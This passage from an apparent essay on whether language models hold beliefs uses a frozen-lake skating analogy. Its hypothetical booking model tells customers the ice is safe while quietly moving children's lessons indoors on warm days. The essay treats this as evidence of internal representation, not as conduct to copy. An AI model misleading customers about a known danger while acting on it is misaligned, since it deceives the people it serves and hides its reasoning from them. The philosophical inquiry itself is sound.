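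We could compare what the skater said with where she walked. In an ordinary conversation, a language model only produces text, so, as Smith and colleagues point out, it is unclear which of two contradictory statements should count as its belief. We can also be fairly sure that most skaters want to stay dry, but we know much less about what, if anything, a language model wants.

More evidence may come from systems that can take actions. Suppose the skating business lets a language model run its bookings. The model tells customers that the ice is safe, but on days when the temperature has been above freezing, and only then, it quietly moves every children's lesson to an indoor rink. That would be much better evidence that the model had represented the danger and was using that representation to guide its actions. It might still be following a rule about children and warm weather learned in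 training. One could test this by telling it that the lake now had a refrigerated floor and seeing whether it moved the lessons back.
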